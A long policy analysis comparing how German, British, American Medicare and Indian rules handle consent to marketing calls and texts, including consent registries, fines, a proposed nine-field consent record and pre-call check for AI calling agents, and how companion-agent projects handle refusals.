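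Of the 19,172 complainants whose numbers came from WRM, 17,963 had registered before Quick Tax Claims existed. The tribunal could reject those consents without examining the web page. An AI agent's software could run the same check on every lead by comparing the date of consent with the date the company was founded. The check wouldn't catch an older company that joined the list after the person registered. To catch that, the buyer needs a copy of the page as it stood on the day the person registered.

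### Which companies, and selling what?

German law requires a consumer's prior express consent for any sales call, whether a person or a machine is speaking. The Federal Court of Justice (BGH), the country's highest civil court, treats consent as specific only if it makes clear which companies may advertise and for which products or services.

In the BGH's *Versand unerbetener Werbe-E-Mails* (2017), a sales agent had received emails advertising a publisher's products. The publisher said he had agreed to them while downloading free software from a site whose terms linked to a list of 26 sponsors, one of which sent the emails. The judges assumed this was true and still found the consent invalid, because the list named the sponsors but not what they would advertise, and a company can change its products at any time. Some sponsors were also marketing firms that ran campaigns for clients, so the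 list didn't identify every company whose products might be advertised. A list that included a company selling AI calling services would have the same problem.

The prize-draw operator Planet49 had a better list. It gave the address, line of business and means of contact for each of 57 companies, with a link to remove the company. If people didn't remove enough companies, Planet49 could choose up to 30 for them. The BGH's *Cookie-Einwilligung II* (2020) found no valid consent here either, because the design led people to give up and let Planet49 choose. The judges noted that the lower court hadn't rejected the consent for the list's length alone, which leaves open how they would treat a long list that was easy to use.

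A Frankfurt appeals court rejected consent wording that used industry labels readers have to interpret, according to the Certified Senders Alliance's *Wirksame Einwilligung bei Sponsoring unter Beruecksichtigung der aktuellen Rechtsprechung* (2019). The internet industry association eco has told German companies that consent covers only the company it expressly names, even within a corporate group.

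British and German judges have disagreed about whether consent to sales calls is freely given when a prize draw requires it for entry. One German court found it voluntary because nobody has to take part (IFH Köln's *ECC Rechtstipp 2019 Nr 169 August 2019* (2019)). The British tribunal thought it wasn't freely given. The German view is reasonable if the entrant knows who will call and about what, because swapping a phone number for a chance at a voucher is then an ordinary bargain. Entrants didn't know who would call or about what in the prize draws that reached the BGH and the tribunal.

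European advertisers, like American callers, have to prove the consent they rely on. Since October 2021, Germany has also required companies to document consent to telephone marketing and keep the records. Its network regulator issued the first fines for breaking this duty in 2025 (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). The duty makes enforcement simpler, because the regulator can penalize a missing record without working out what each person clicked. Britain can reach a similar result without such a duty. AFK Letters, which writes letters seeking refunds for its customers, said it couldn't show consent because it had deleted the data, but it was still fined £90,000 (ICO, *Compensation company fined £90,000 for unlawful marketing calls*, 2025).

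### Asking again with a second message

Many German websites confirm consent with a "double opt-in". The visitor enters an email address, the site emails a link to it, and the consent counts only after the visitor clicks the link. If a bot enters a stranger's address, the consent doesn't count unless the stranger clicks.

The publisher in the 2017 case also claimed to have used a double opt-in. But the confirmation email had the subject line "Download link", and clicking the link both started the download and accepted terms that included the sponsors' advertising. The email therefore bundled consent just as the first form had, and anyone who wanted the software would have clicked the link.

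A confirmation email also doesn't show who owns a phone number. For AI calls, the message has to go to the phone, as some websites' one-time codes do. It could do more than a code if it had to contain the whole consent, such as "Reply YES if Acme Insurance may phone you with an AI voice about car insurance." That uses 79 of a standard text's 160 characters. The names alone of Planet49's 57 companies, at 15 characters each, would have needed about six texts, so a lead generator would have to choose a few companies.

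Like a one-time code, this would put off some real shoppers. It would also send a stranger one unwanted text each time a bot entered their number in a form, but that is much better than the seven calls each buyer of a fresh lead makes in the earlier illustrative example.

### What a breach costs

The ICO's recent fines look large until they are divided by the number of messages.

| Company | Contacts | Fine | Fine per contact |
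|---|---|---|---|
| ZMLUK | 67.8 million emails | £105,000 | 0.15p |
| Quick Tax Claims | 7.9 million texts | £120,000 | 1.5p |
| Green Spark Energy | 9.5 million calls | £250,000 | 2.6p |
| Allay Claims | 4.0 million texts | £120,000 | 3.0p |
| Home Improvement Marketing | 2.4 million calls | £300,000 | 12p |
| Thermotech Wall and Loft Surveys | 575,000 calls | £240,000 | 42p |
| Jacksons Marketing | 230,000 calls | £130,000 | 57p |
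| AFK Letters | 95,277 calls | £90,000 | 94p |

ZMLUK made about 700 times as many contacts as AFK Letters and paid a fine only slightly larger. Emails are less intrusive than calls, but even among the callers, fines mostly don't rise in proportion to the number of contacts. One reason is that the ICO sets fines partly by comparison with earlier ones. For Quick Tax Claims, it compared four cases involving 2.7 to 5.3 million texts, with fines of £110,000 to £140,000. It started at £110,000 and added £10,000 because most of the texts had no way to opt out. The company said it had made £20,000 from the campaign and that the fine would bankrupt it. The First-tier Tribunal upheld the fine in July 2025. The legal maximum was £500,000 at the time, and Parliament has since raised it.

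These amounts are tiny beside the $500 per call that American plaintiffs can claim. If an AI call costs about 10 cents, a fine like Green Spark's would raise the cost by roughly a third, but only for a company certain to be caught, and few are. *Legitimate firms face double whammy from robo-calls*, in the trade publication Decision Marketing, reported that the ICO fined 63 companies a total of £7.1 million between 2021 and 2025. Britain's rule is therefore stricter than the American one but carries much smaller penalties. Companies would find a naming rule much harder to ignore if it were backed by American damages.

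Calls are also less likely than texts to be reported. About one in 75 of the texts that Quick Tax Claims delivered led to a report, compared with one in 19,000 of Green Spark's calls. People can report a text in seconds by forwarding it, which they can't do with a call.

AI voices may widen this gap. Green Spark and Home Improvement Marketing used "avatar" software that let call agents abroad play clips recorded by voice actors, so people thought they were talking to "Jo, Helen or Ian" in the UK. The ICO's *Warning over robo calls as energy firms fined half a million pounds* (2025) treated these as automated calls even though a person chose each clip, so a call in which software chooses the words should count too. The ICO advised people to listen for delays, repeated phrases and agents who all sound the same. An AI agent that composes its own answers would show fewer of these signs.

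Naming rules have no effect on callers who never ask for consent. Mathew Terry, a director of both avatar companies, told investigators that "no consent was obtained". In the Thermotech case, the ICO found messages between a director and an overseas call center about calling numbers on the TPS register until the company was caught, then closing it and starting another. A new company should have no consents that name it, so this tactic is easy to prove, but it is still hard to prevent.

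The German figures are no more encouraging. The Bundesnetzagentur imposed €1.1 million in fines in 13 major cases in 2025, down from €1.37 million the year before, while complaints rose again. Complaints can rise because people have learned where to send them, so the increase doesn't prove that the rules have failed. German recipients can also go to court themselves. In a judgment published by Gesetze Bayern (2021), a man obtained an order against an email advertiser, with a penalty of up to €250,000 for each breach. The order protects him well but doesn't cover anyone else on the advertiser's list.

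### Medicare regulates the sale of the lead

Medicare is the US public health insurance program, mainly for people aged 65 and over. Private insurers also sell Medicare plans under contract with the government, and they use agents, brokers and lead generators to find customers. Since October 1, 2024, these organizations have needed a person's prior express written consent before sharing that person's details with one another. The consent form must name each organization and offer a separate choice for each, according to Ritter Insurance Marketing's *Guidelines for Sharing Personal Beneficiary Data with Other TPMOs*.

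The Medicare rule closely resembles the FCC's one-to-one rule that the Eleventh Circuit struck down, but it has a different legal basis. The Medicare statute lets the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program, set marketing conditions for the insurers it contracts with, so the court's reading of "prior express consent" in the TCPA doesn't decide what CMS may require. The TCPA covers the call, while the Medicare rule covers the handover of data and so applies even if the buyer dials by hand, as the National Law Review noted. An AI agent that phones a Medicare lead has to comply with both.

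Regulating the handover puts the duty on the company that has the web form, which is a practical advantage. A broker with a month-old lead can't resell it unless the shopper has consented to the new buyer by name, and few brokers could go back and ask.

CMS has since loosened other parts of its marketing rules. A rule published in April 2026 reversed several safeguards introduced in 2023, with the marketing changes taking effect on October 1 (Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes CY 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rule* (2026)). The data-sharing consent dates from 2024 and appears to have survived. Two of the changes bear on AI callers:

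- Agents used to wait 48 hours between a person's written agreement to discuss plans and the discussion itself. They can now go ahead on the same call, so an AI agent could obtain the agreement and start selling a minute later.
- Marketers now have to record only the calls that end in an enrollment, according to Integrity's *CMS 2027 final rule guide*. A call that ends with "How did you get my number?" need not leave a recording, although it is the kind an investigator would most want to hear.

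### Ways round a name

A simple way to get round a naming requirement is to name hundreds of companies. ZMLUK's emails relied on consent collected by a website that listed 361 partner companies and didn't let visitors choose among them. The ICO rejected that consent and held ZMLUK responsible as the sender, although the emails were for another company (ICO's *Fines of £225,000 for nuisance marketing messages* (2026)).

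If a regulator requires a separate box for each company, the website can add a button that ticks them all. WRM's "fine-tune" page offered "all" as well as single companies. At two seconds a box, a visitor would need 12 minutes to go through 361 companies, so nearly everyone would either press "all" or leave. A limit on how many companies one form may cover, perhaps five, would stop both tricks. It would also be easy to enforce, because software can count the names without having to judge whether a visitor read them.

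A lead generator can meet a naming requirement by getting consent for itself alone, then calling the person and connecting anyone who is interested to whichever seller pays for the call. CMS left an opening for this when it issued the data-sharing rule, saying that written consent may not be necessary if a person can be connected to another organization in real time (National Law Review). CMS gave the harmless example of someone who phones for information about plans and needs an agent's help, but a lead generator might try to apply the same reasoning to calls it places itself.

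AI agents make such calls much cheaper. MediaAlpha sold some transferred calls for over $100. If an agent costs 10 cents a call and a human caller costs $1 (illustrative figures), one $100 transfer pays for 1,000 calls by the agent or 100 by the human. With an agent, the lead generator could call a long list of people who had agreed to hear from a company they had never heard of, before choosing which sellers it was calling for.

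The British regulations guard against this better, because they cover anyone who "instigates" a call as well as whoever places it. The ICO penalized Home Improvement Marketing for calls that an overseas call center made on its behalf (*Home Improvement Marketing Ltd enforcement notice*, 2025). A seller that orders transfers from a lead generator could count as an instigator too, and would then need consent of its own.

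American regulators could instead treat the transfer as a new contact. The AI agent would have to ask "May I connect you to Acme Insurance about car insurance?" and wait for an answer. A yes at that moment is better informed than nearly any tick on a web form because it applies to one company and one subject. That consent wouldn't cover the first call, so the lead generator should also disclose on the original form that it calls to sell other companies' products.

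Companies can also claim that they don't need consent. Allay Claims told the ICO that its 4 million marketing texts were service updates. It also claimed the exception for existing customers, but didn't qualify because it hadn't given people a simple way to refuse marketing when it collected their details.

The ICO's guidance tells a company with several brands not to assume that one consent covers them all. If someone opts out of one brand, the company should assume that the refusal covers every brand unless the person says otherwise. The proposal from American banks, debt collectors and consumer advocates would instead, in some cases, let a refusal apply to only one division.

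### Who loses when consent needs a name

An example with illustrative figures shows how much small sellers could lose if, as LendingTree warned, shoppers choose the names they know. In the example, a comparison site works with 4 national insurers and 16 local agents, and sells each lead to five of them at random. When the site has to ask for consent to each seller by name, the average shopper in the example ticks two national insurers and one local agent.

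| Per 1,000 shoppers | Sold at random | Chosen by name |
|---|---|---|
| Leads to national insurers | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Leads to local agents | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Possible quotes per shopper | 5 | 3 |

The local agents lose three quarters of their leads. A national insurer can also collect consent on its own website, where it is the only company named. Its customers already know it, so a naming rule has almost no effect on it.

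The site could recover much of this by picking suitable sellers before it asks for consent, as the FCC's rule would have allowed. If it suggested three in random order and described what each offers, local agents would compete on their offers rather than on name recognition. Each lead would also be worth more to them, since fewer rivals would be calling the same person.

Large groups bear some of the burden too. Under British guidance, German law and the Medicare rule, a company can't pass a customer's details to a sister company just because they have the same owner. Small Medicare agents are also affected because, according to Ritter Insurance Marketing, an independent agent can't share a client's details with another independent agent in the same network without prior written consent. A client who wants the referral has to sign first, or stay on the line while the first agent connects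 the second.

The best evidence of a real burden on shoppers concerns the 48-hour wait, not the naming rule. CMS dropped the wait because it often held back people who were ready to go ahead, according to RISE's *7 marketing changes in the 2027 Medicare Advantage final rule*. That is a fair complaint about a delay that applied to everyone. Naming a company in a form takes far less of the shopper's time, and it protects people who have had serious problems with misleading marketing. Georgetown CHIR's *How CMS Policies to Reverse Protections for Medicare Beneficiaries* notes that such marketing has left some people enrolled in plans without knowing it.

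## Does consent hold better when someone other than the caller keeps the record?

A caller can invent a consent in its own files, but it can't easily add one to a list that someone else keeps. A consent registry is a database of consents that a third party keeps and checks before contact. It works well against forged and outdated consents, but less well when a misleading page got someone to actually agree, and it doesn't stop callers who reach people by another route. Much of the evidence comes from India, which is trying this design on a very large scale.

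### How India checks marketing before delivering it

The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) issued the regulations behind the system in July 2018, according to Indian Infrastructure (2026). They put phone companies between the sender and the person:

1. A business that wants to market by phone or text registers as a sender, as does any telemarketer it hires.
2. For texts, it also registers the sender names it will use and templates of the wording.
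3. It places promotional calls from numbers that begin with 140, so both the phone company and the person can recognize them. Banks, insurers and government bodies use numbers beginning with 1600 for service calls.
4. Before delivering a promotional call or text, the phone company checks whether the recipient has registered a preference against that kind of marketing. If so, it blocks the message.
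5. A business that has the person's explicit consent may contact them despite the preference. The registry is there to let the phone company verify that consent.

Senders need consent in fewer cases in India than in the United States. More than 1.12 billion of India's 1.35 billion phone subscribers have registered no preference, and registered senders may contact them without it. Consent matters for the 224 million who have refused some or all marketing, because it overrides their refusal.

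Companies have a reason to claim consent. TRAI (2025) observed that many spam complaints were about businesses the customer had once bought from. When TRAI investigated, those businesses often said they had consent, but they had frequently collected it on paper or in other ways that nobody could verify. Some customers reported that companies had obtained their numbers by deception or unauthorized sharing.

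The rules already called for companies to collect consents digitally and enter them in a registry that the phone companies maintain. But *TRAI-RBI Digital Consent Acquisition Pilot* (Bhatia and Sundaram, 2025) explains that the 2018 regulations didn't compel businesses to upload the consents they already held. A bank had little reason to do so voluntarily, since customers could see and cancel a consent in the registry but not a form in the bank's filing cabinet. A deadline after which unregistered consents stopped counting would have reversed that incentive.

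### The pilot with eleven banks

In June 2025 TRAI ordered phone companies to test the registry with banks first, because so much fraud comes from callers who claim to be from a bank. The order called for a three-month trial, according to Mondaq. Customers were not due to start receiving messages until December, and TRAI then expected to finish the trial by February 2026, eight months after the order.

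Nine phone companies and eleven banks took part, including the State Bank of India, HDFC Bank and ICICI Bank. Bhatia and Sundaram describe the procedure:

- Each bank uploads a sample of the consents it already holds.
- The customers in the sample get one text from the number 127000, with a link that expires.
- The link opens a page run by the phone company, which asks for no personal or financial details.
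- The page shows every consent that the eleven banks have recorded for that phone number. The customer can keep each one, limit it to certain categories or revoke it.
- The registry passes the choice to the phone company's text filter, which blocks promotional texts that no longer have consent.

This solves a problem for customers that American opt-out rules leave open. With a page like this, a shopper could in one step refuse every company that held a consent, including those that had never called.

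The weak point is that many customers will ignore the text, some with good reason, because a text with a link about your bank looks just like a common scam. If the old consent stays in force when a customer doesn't reply, the registry will have turned a claim that nobody could verify into an official record, which would launder it more thoroughly than any lead broker could. Old consents should lapse unless the customer confirms them. Banks would lose most of their lists, but they could ask again the next time a customer opened the app.

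### Calls that go around the system

The April to June 2026 figures in TRAI's *Quarterly Highlights of Action Against Unsolicited Commercial Communications (UCC)* (2026) suggest that checking before delivery works much better for texts than for calls. The last row comes from AI systems that look for suspicious patterns, mainly to catch marketers using ordinary ten-digit numbers.

| | Calls | Texts |
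|---|---|---|
| Sent through the registered system | 13.16 billion promotional calls | 248.06 billion commercial texts |
| Blocked because of the recipient's preferences | 1.48 billion | 7.30 billion |
| Flagged as suspected spam | 22.99 billion | 1.44 billion |

The system blocked about five texts for every one flagged as suspected spam. For calls, the AI flagged more than 15 for every one the system blocked. The flagged calls came to about 17 per subscriber in three months. The gap between texts and calls may be partly an artifact, because software may be worse at spotting spam texts, and a flag is only a suspicion. But there is good reason to expect a gap, because a phone company can compare a text with its registered template before delivering it, whereas a sales call from an ordinary mobile number looks like any other call until somebody speaks.

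Business Standard's *Trai sees drop in spam calls on network* (2026) and Business Today's *15.29 lakh spam complaints in 3 months* (2026) give mixed figures for the next quarter.

| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 1.085 million | 1.529 million |
| Complaints that qualified for action | 0.553 million | 0.723 million |
| Lines barred for 15 days | 137,053 | 110,325 |
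| Lines disconnected for repeat violations | 46,786 | about 13,200 at four operators |
| Calls flagged as suspected spam | 22.99 billion | 18.28 billion |

Complaints rose 41% while suspected spam calls fell 20.5%. The complaint count is less reliable. In the earlier quarter, 89% of complaints came through TRAI's own app, which people had downloaded 3.3 million times, or at most once for every 400 subscribers, so a few thousand additional enthusiastic users could change the total. The fall in flagged calls may be real, since phone companies began sending warnings to suspected spammers in late June and issued 243,000 within a week. It may also reflect some callers learning to avoid the patterns the software looks for. Neither trend is evidence about the consent registry, which had reached only a sample of bank customers.

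Disconnections fell. In the later quarter, Airtel disconnected 7,889 lines, Jio 4,963 and Vi 355, while the state-owned BSNL disconnected none. BSNL may have had few repeat offenders, but phone companies earn money from the traffic they are supposed to police, so a system that relies on them also needs someone to check on them.

### The September 2026 rules

Rules that India's TRAI announced in September 2026 are meant to reach the callers outside the system. Phone companies must identify numbers that are very likely to be sending spam and share them with one another, according to Deccan Chronicle's *TRAI Tightens Anti-Spam Rules, Brings AI-based Detection, Automated Calls Under Framework* (2026). They must act on these suspicions even without a complaint. Kumar's *Trai Orders Telecom Firms To Act Against AI-Flagged Spammers Without Consumer Complaints* lists the steps as verifying the sender's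 details, restarting the identity checks, and disconnecting repeat offenders.

Other parts of the package, which ProKerala's *TRAI tightens spam rules, mandates pre-declaration for robocalls* (2026) describes, bear directly on AI callers:

- A business may use a person's inquiry as its reason for marketing to them for only seven days.
- Automated calls that use a prerecorded voice need a "pre-declaration", and calls from automated systems that lack the required one count as spam.
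- Automated calls carry a charge of 0.05 rupees each.

The seven-day limit is the most useful of these. In the United States, a similar limit would undercut the trade in months-old leads, and software can enforce it by comparing two dates. The charge is too small to matter to a company that uses AI agents. It would be less than $600 for a million calls, which adds well under 1% to the illustrative 10-cent cost of an AI call. The charge may deter someone who plays a recording to millions of numbers, because those calls cost far less to make. It is unclear whether the declaration covers an agent that composes its own sentences, because the rule mentions prerecorded voices but its penalty refers to automated systems generally.

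In its April comments on the draft, *Draft Telecom Commercial Communications Customer Preference (Third Amendment) Regulations, 2026* (Consumer Care Society, 2026), a Bengaluru consumer group predicted that spammers would respond with call farms staffed by people, callers spread over many SIM cards and identities, and "Consent Laundering". AI agents make using many SIM cards more attractive. An agent that places 3,000 calls a day from one number is easy to spot, but the same calls spread over 100 numbers come to 30 each, about what a busy salesperson makes.

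The society also argued that the rules burden the public too much. People must choose among categories, channels and time bands, and the society warned that many would give up and accept the default. It proposed that consents expire after six months unless renewed, and that people receive a notice whenever a company uses one. Expiry would work well in a registry because nobody would have to remember it. A notice at every use would double the number of messages, so a monthly summary would be better.

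### What a registry stops and what it lets through

A registry that asks the phone's owner to confirm each consent would have stopped several of the forgeries in the American cases. None of the companies that handled Joseph Mantha's lead could have added a consent to such a registry without a reply from his phone. Prospects DM's supposed website visitors would also have had to confirm theirs.

Phone companies also know when a number changes hands, which callers often can't tell. The FCC already uses this information in a narrow registry, the Reassigned Numbers Database. A caller submits a phone number and the date it got consent, and learns whether a phone company has permanently disconnected the number since then. This catches consent given by a number's previous owner, but it can't show that anyone consented in the first place.

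A registry creates its own problem because a request for consent is itself an unwanted message if the person never asked for it. In the earlier illustrative case of 25 buyers and 115 AI calls, suppose the shopper would say yes to three of the five companies that buy the lead on the first day, and to no one else.

| Rule | Requests for consent | AI calls |
|---|---|---|
| No registry | 0 | 115 |
| Registry, and every buyer may ask once | 25 | 21 |
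| Registry, and buyers may ask only in the first seven days | 5 | 21 |

Either version of the registry removes more than 80% of the calls, and the seven-day limit removes most of the requests. Without a limit, all 1,000 companies on the form's partner list could send a request, and the shopper would be worse off than before. Each company should also get only one attempt, because an AI agent can reword a request indefinitely.

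A registry can't show whether the person understood what they agreed to. Someone who wants one of Fluent's gift cards will probably also reply YES to a text, and the registry's record of that reply would be genuine. It would help if the phone company wrote the text, so that a lead generator couldn't call it "confirming your reward". But the visitor would still remember the promise on the web page, and only a rule against tying consent to a prize would deal with that.

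Senders can also get marketing past India's preference system, which blocks promotional messages, by registering an advertisement as a service notice. The Consumer Care Society wants AI to check templates a second time to catch this. That could work for texts, but a call has no template, and an agent that phones about a delivery can start selling halfway through.

### What American carriers can require for texts

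US mobile carriers run a looser check. A business that sends bulk texts from ordinary ten-digit numbers must register itself and each campaign, with sample messages and a description of how people opt in. The messaging principles of CTIA, the carriers' trade association, go further than the FCC's canceled one-to-one rule. Under them, an opt-in isn't transferable and covers only the sender and campaign it was obtained for, and senders shouldn't use bought, rented or shared lists. That would rule out nearly every lead in the market that Vekaria and colleagues studied.

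Carriers can demand this although the FCC could not, because a carrier doesn't need authority from Congress to set terms for the businesses that use its network. In 2018 the FCC classified texting as an "information service", which freed carriers from having to carry everyone's texts. They still have to carry ordinary phone calls, though they may block calls that are likely to be illegal or unwanted. *Facebook v. Duguid* left AI agents that text almost without a consent rule, so the carriers' rule against bought opt-ins protects people there, but it doesn't protect them from agents that make voice calls.

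The objections to private rules are serious. The FCC had to publish its proposal, take comments and defend the result in court, while carriers can change their terms without doing any of this. If reviewers reject a charity's campaign, the charity has to appeal to the companies that rejected it. The fees and paperwork are a nuisance for a sports club with fifty members, though trivial for a retailer with a million customers. Carriers also earn money on each text, as Indian phone companies do on each call.

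The check is also less thorough than a consent registry. Reviewers look at a description of the opt-in and perhaps a sample page, not at each recipient's consent. A company can describe a proper form, pass the review and then upload a contact list it bought, and carriers will notice only if people complain. I expect this to deter established brands, which would be seriously harmed by having their texts blocked, more than companies that can register again under another name.

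### Messaging platforms and AI-voice vendors

WhatsApp, which Meta owns, also requires businesses to have a person's opt-in before messaging them first. Its advantage is that it can see when users block or report a business, which takes only a few taps, and Meta restricts businesses that are blocked or reported too often. Meta also limits how many marketing messages one person gets from all businesses combined. No caller could enforce such a limit alone, and the proposed exemption for political calls doesn't include one.

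But Meta charges businesses for marketing messages, so it gains from letting more through. Penalties based on complaints also come only after people have received the unwanted messages, and they work better against a business that annoys everyone than against one that annoys people who don't bother to report it.

AI-voice vendors are well placed to spot bad consent, but their contracts usually only require the customer to promise that it has permission. Such promises proved worthless in Mantha's case. A vendor could instead use the replies its software receives on every answered call. Suppose 1% of people on genuine lists tell the agent they never agreed to a call, and 10% on forged lists do (both figures are illustrative). After 200 answered calls, the vendor would expect about 2 such replies from a genuine list and 20 from a forged one. That difference is large enough to justify suspending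 the customer, or at least demanding its consent records.

A vendor that did this would lose customers to one that didn't, so few will do it voluntarily. Liability would give them a reason to. If courts treat a vendor that dials and talks as an "initiator" of the call, 200 calls to a forged list could cost it $100,000 at the statutory $500 per call.

### Who may put calls on the phone network

Other controls apply further upstream, to the phone companies that let calls onto the network. In the United States, phone companies file their plans for preventing illegal robocalls in an FCC database, and other companies must refuse calls received directly from a provider that isn't listed. Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database* reports state attorneys general's suggestions for improving it. The FCC's November vote on Chinese telecom firms, which Phillips reported, is a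 similar control.

These measures don't check consent. A phone company can file a good plan and still carry calls to people who never agreed to them. An American carrier, Lingo Telecom, put the fake Biden calls on the network. Network controls still matter because the other rules work only if someone can find the caller. Statutory damages and a registry's blacklist don't affect a company that can reappear the next day with new numbers.

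India has also tightened identity checks for SIM cards, with rules published in August 2026 that spell out how phone companies must confirm a person's identity before issuing one, according to Hindustan Times' *Government scraps plan for shared biometric database of telecom users* (2026). That should make it more expensive to run an AI agent on 100 SIM cards under invented names, though an operator could still pay 100 real people to lend their names.

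### The privacy cost of a central list

The same Indian rules dropped a plan for a shared biometric database of phone users that had been in a draft 11 months earlier. A consent registry would hold less sensitive data than fingerprints, but it would still show where people bank, which insurers they have approached and perhaps which illnesses they have asked about. It would also be a list of working phone numbers, which would be useful to scammers. The phone companies that keep it also have their own products to sell to the people on it.

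Hashing the phone numbers, which turns each one into a code that can't be directly reversed, doesn't protect them much. There are only 10 billion possible ten-digit numbers, so a thief could compute the code for every one on an ordinary computer in minutes and match the results against the list.

Limiting what a caller can ask works better. The registry could let a company check only whether the person at a given number has consented to its calls about a given subject, and return yes or no. A company that submitted every number in the country would learn only who had agreed to hear from it, which it is entitled to know. The Reassigned Numbers Database already works much like this, since it confirms that a number has changed hands without disclosing who has it now. The registry's operator would still see everything, so its own use of the data needs strict limits.

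Another option is to split the operator's role among several companies. India's data-protection law provides for "consent managers", independent companies through which people can give, review and withdraw consent to the use of their personal data. If many of them compete, no single one holds everybody's record. Companies have been able to apply for registration since November 13, 2026. They must be incorporated in India and have a net worth of at least 20 million rupees, a little over $200,000, according to ProKerala's *Personal data protection* (2026). That is low for a company that may guard millions of people's records, so a lot will depend on supervision by the Data Protection Board. *DPDP Dilemma* (Verma, 2026) questions whether the board is ready.

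The consent managers won't replace the phone companies' registry, because they cover how data is used and the registry covers the delivery of calls and texts. Someone who goes through a consent manager to withdraw a bank's permission to use their details would reasonably expect the bank's sales calls to stop too. Unless the two systems exchange withdrawals, the phone company will still find a valid consent in its own registry and connect the call.

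## How can an AI agent be made to respect consent, and can one give it?

An AI agent respects consent most reliably when a program, rather than the model, decides whether a call goes out. Just before each call, the program must check a record that lists what the person agreed to in separate fields. Consent can also come from a person's own AI agent, which may tick the box on a web form. US law often holds people to what their software agrees to, but a tick the person never knew about is weak evidence of the express consent that automated calls need.

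### Nine fields

To check whether Acme Insurance's AI agent may phone someone about car insurance, software needs more than the usual line in a lead file. A record with the following fields would be enough.

| Field | Example | If it is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Phone number and name | Don't call |
| Caller | Acme Insurance | Don't call |
| Purpose | Car insurance quotes | Don't call |
| Channel | Phone | Don't call |
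| AI covered | Yes, a conversation with an AI voice | Leave the lead to a human caller, if the do-not-call rules allow it |
| Date | March 3, 2026 | Don't call |
| Expiry | June 1, 2026 | Use the company's default, counted from the date |
| Proof | Certificate number and a copy of the page | Don't call |
| Where to revoke | The database that stores withdrawals | Don't call |

An empty field should normally stop the call, because the company has to prove consent and can't do so with a blank. The software needs the last field to find out whether the consent is still in force.

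These fields differ from the nine pieces of information that the FCC requires in a written consent, by the count in National Law Review's *TCPA Consent Primer*. The FCC's list includes no expiry date and no separate permission for a talking AI. EPIC, the privacy group, wanted the FCC to require explicit consent to calls with interactive AI, and argued in its *APA Comments* on an FCC proposal that the TCPA already allows this. Until a regulator or court settles whether consent to "automated calls" covers a conversation with an AI, a caller that leaves out the AI field has to guess.

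The proof field matters most when the person denies having consented. American Home Shield, a home-warranty company, texted someone who, it said, had filled in an online form. It had a good deal of circumstantial evidence, since the plaintiff had filed many TCPA suits, visited lead-generation sites and deleted browser history just before suing. According to Fox Rothschild's *Safe Harbor Saves the Day* (2026), a bare denial of having submitted the form was still enough to leave the question of consent open. The company won anyway under a safe harbor, a legal protection for companies that meet certain conditions.

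The complaint in *Van Elzen v. American Home Shield* (Eastern District of Wisconsin), as the court summarized it, also alleged that the plaintiff's lawyers had demanded proof of consent 25 days before suing and got no reply. A company with all nine fields on file could answer such a letter the same day.

A language model can help create these records, but it shouldn't interpret them on every call. Leads from the same form share the same wording, so a model can read each form once and propose values for the fields, which an employee then checks. If 10,000 leads come from 12 forms, the employee has 12 readings to check. If the model instead decides before each call whether "Acme and its affiliates" covers the caller, it may stretch the consent differently each time, and nobody will notice.

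### The check before each call

The agent shouldn't be able to dial by itself. It should have to ask a separate program, which works through these steps:

1. The agent submits the phone number, the company it is calling for, the subject and the channel.
2. The program looks up the consent record and refuses if there is none, or if a required field is empty.
3. It compares the caller, purpose, channel and AI fields with the request, and today's date with the expiry date.
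4. It checks for a withdrawal, a do-not-call request or a change in who owns the number.
5. It looks up the proof and confirms that it belongs to this lead.
6. It places the call and logs the time and the consent record it relied on.
7. If the person refuses during the call, it stores the refusal before the agent can request another call.

The program controls who gets a call but not what the agent says on it. An agent cleared to discuss car insurance could start selling home insurance partway through. The company can reduce that risk by giving the agent no information about products outside the permitted subject and by checking transcripts afterwards.

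Suppose a company buys 10,000 shared leads at $4 each from several suppliers. The figures in the next table are illustrative. As in the earlier example of forged leads, a tenth of the leads are fake, and the proof check costs 50 cents and catches 80% of the fakes.

| Step | Leads left |
|---|---|
| Leads bought | 10,000 |
| No required field is empty | 8,000 |
| The record names the company | 4,000 |
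| The subject and channel match | 3,600 |
| The consent covers an AI voice | 3,000 |
| The consent hasn't expired | 2,600 |
| The person hasn't withdrawn it, and still has the number | 2,500 |
| The proof matches the lead | 2,300 |

Comparing database entries first cuts the number of proof checks the company pays for from 10,000 to 2,500, and their cost from $5,000 to $1,250.

About 50 of the 2,300 remaining leads are still fake. At seven calls each, that would mean 350 unlawful calls, compared with 7,000 if the company had called every fake on the original list. The company could remove most of the remaining fakes by sending a confirmation text to each phone.

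The company has spent $41,250 on 2,300 usable leads, or about $18 each. It would do better to buy leads whose consent already names it, as long as they cost less than that. A company that never runs the check sees only the $4 price, which is one reason the market for vague consents survives.

### Who has the final say on sending

Some AI agents already decide for themselves when to contact their own users. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) compares how developers build these agents, based on the code and prompts of 12 open-source projects. Four were companions, meant to act as a friend or partner; four were assistants, meant to help with tasks; one was both; and three were components for other systems. The researchers didn't run the software, so their findings describe what the developers set up, not how the agents behave.

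They also interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own AI companions, nine of whom described the agent as a romantic partner.

Assistants and companions send unrequested messages for different reasons. Assistants need a task, so GAIA acts by itself only on explicit reminders and tracked tasks, and Sentient uses a model to judge whether a suggestion is worth sending. Companions can make contact because nothing has happened. In Miru, a long silence or an unanswered message is a reason to send a light greeting, and N.E.K.O invites its user to play small games.

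Like the companions, a sales agent may treat silence as a reason to try again. But a person who has ignored three calls may be refusing in the least confrontational way.

Feng and colleagues found that a refusal has very different effects depending on how the developers handled it:

| Project | What happens after the user declines | What makes it hold |
|---|---|---|
| N.E.K.O | The next game invitation waits longer | Code |
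| Leon | Similar suggestions become rarer | Code, after a model decides that the reply was a refusal |
| GAIA | The prompt tells the model not to repeat the offer | The model's compliance |
| Miru | The response goes into a record of the relationship | The model's later reading of that record |

An agent that has to stop and one that only tends to stop will both reply politely to a "no", so the user can't tell them apart in conversation.

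Defaults matter too. One component, dylan-heartbeat, wakes the model after a period of silence. The model has to produce a specific marker to stay quiet, and the program normally sends anything else it writes to the user's phone. If the model omits the marker, the user gets a message, which wouldn't happen if the program required a marker to send one.

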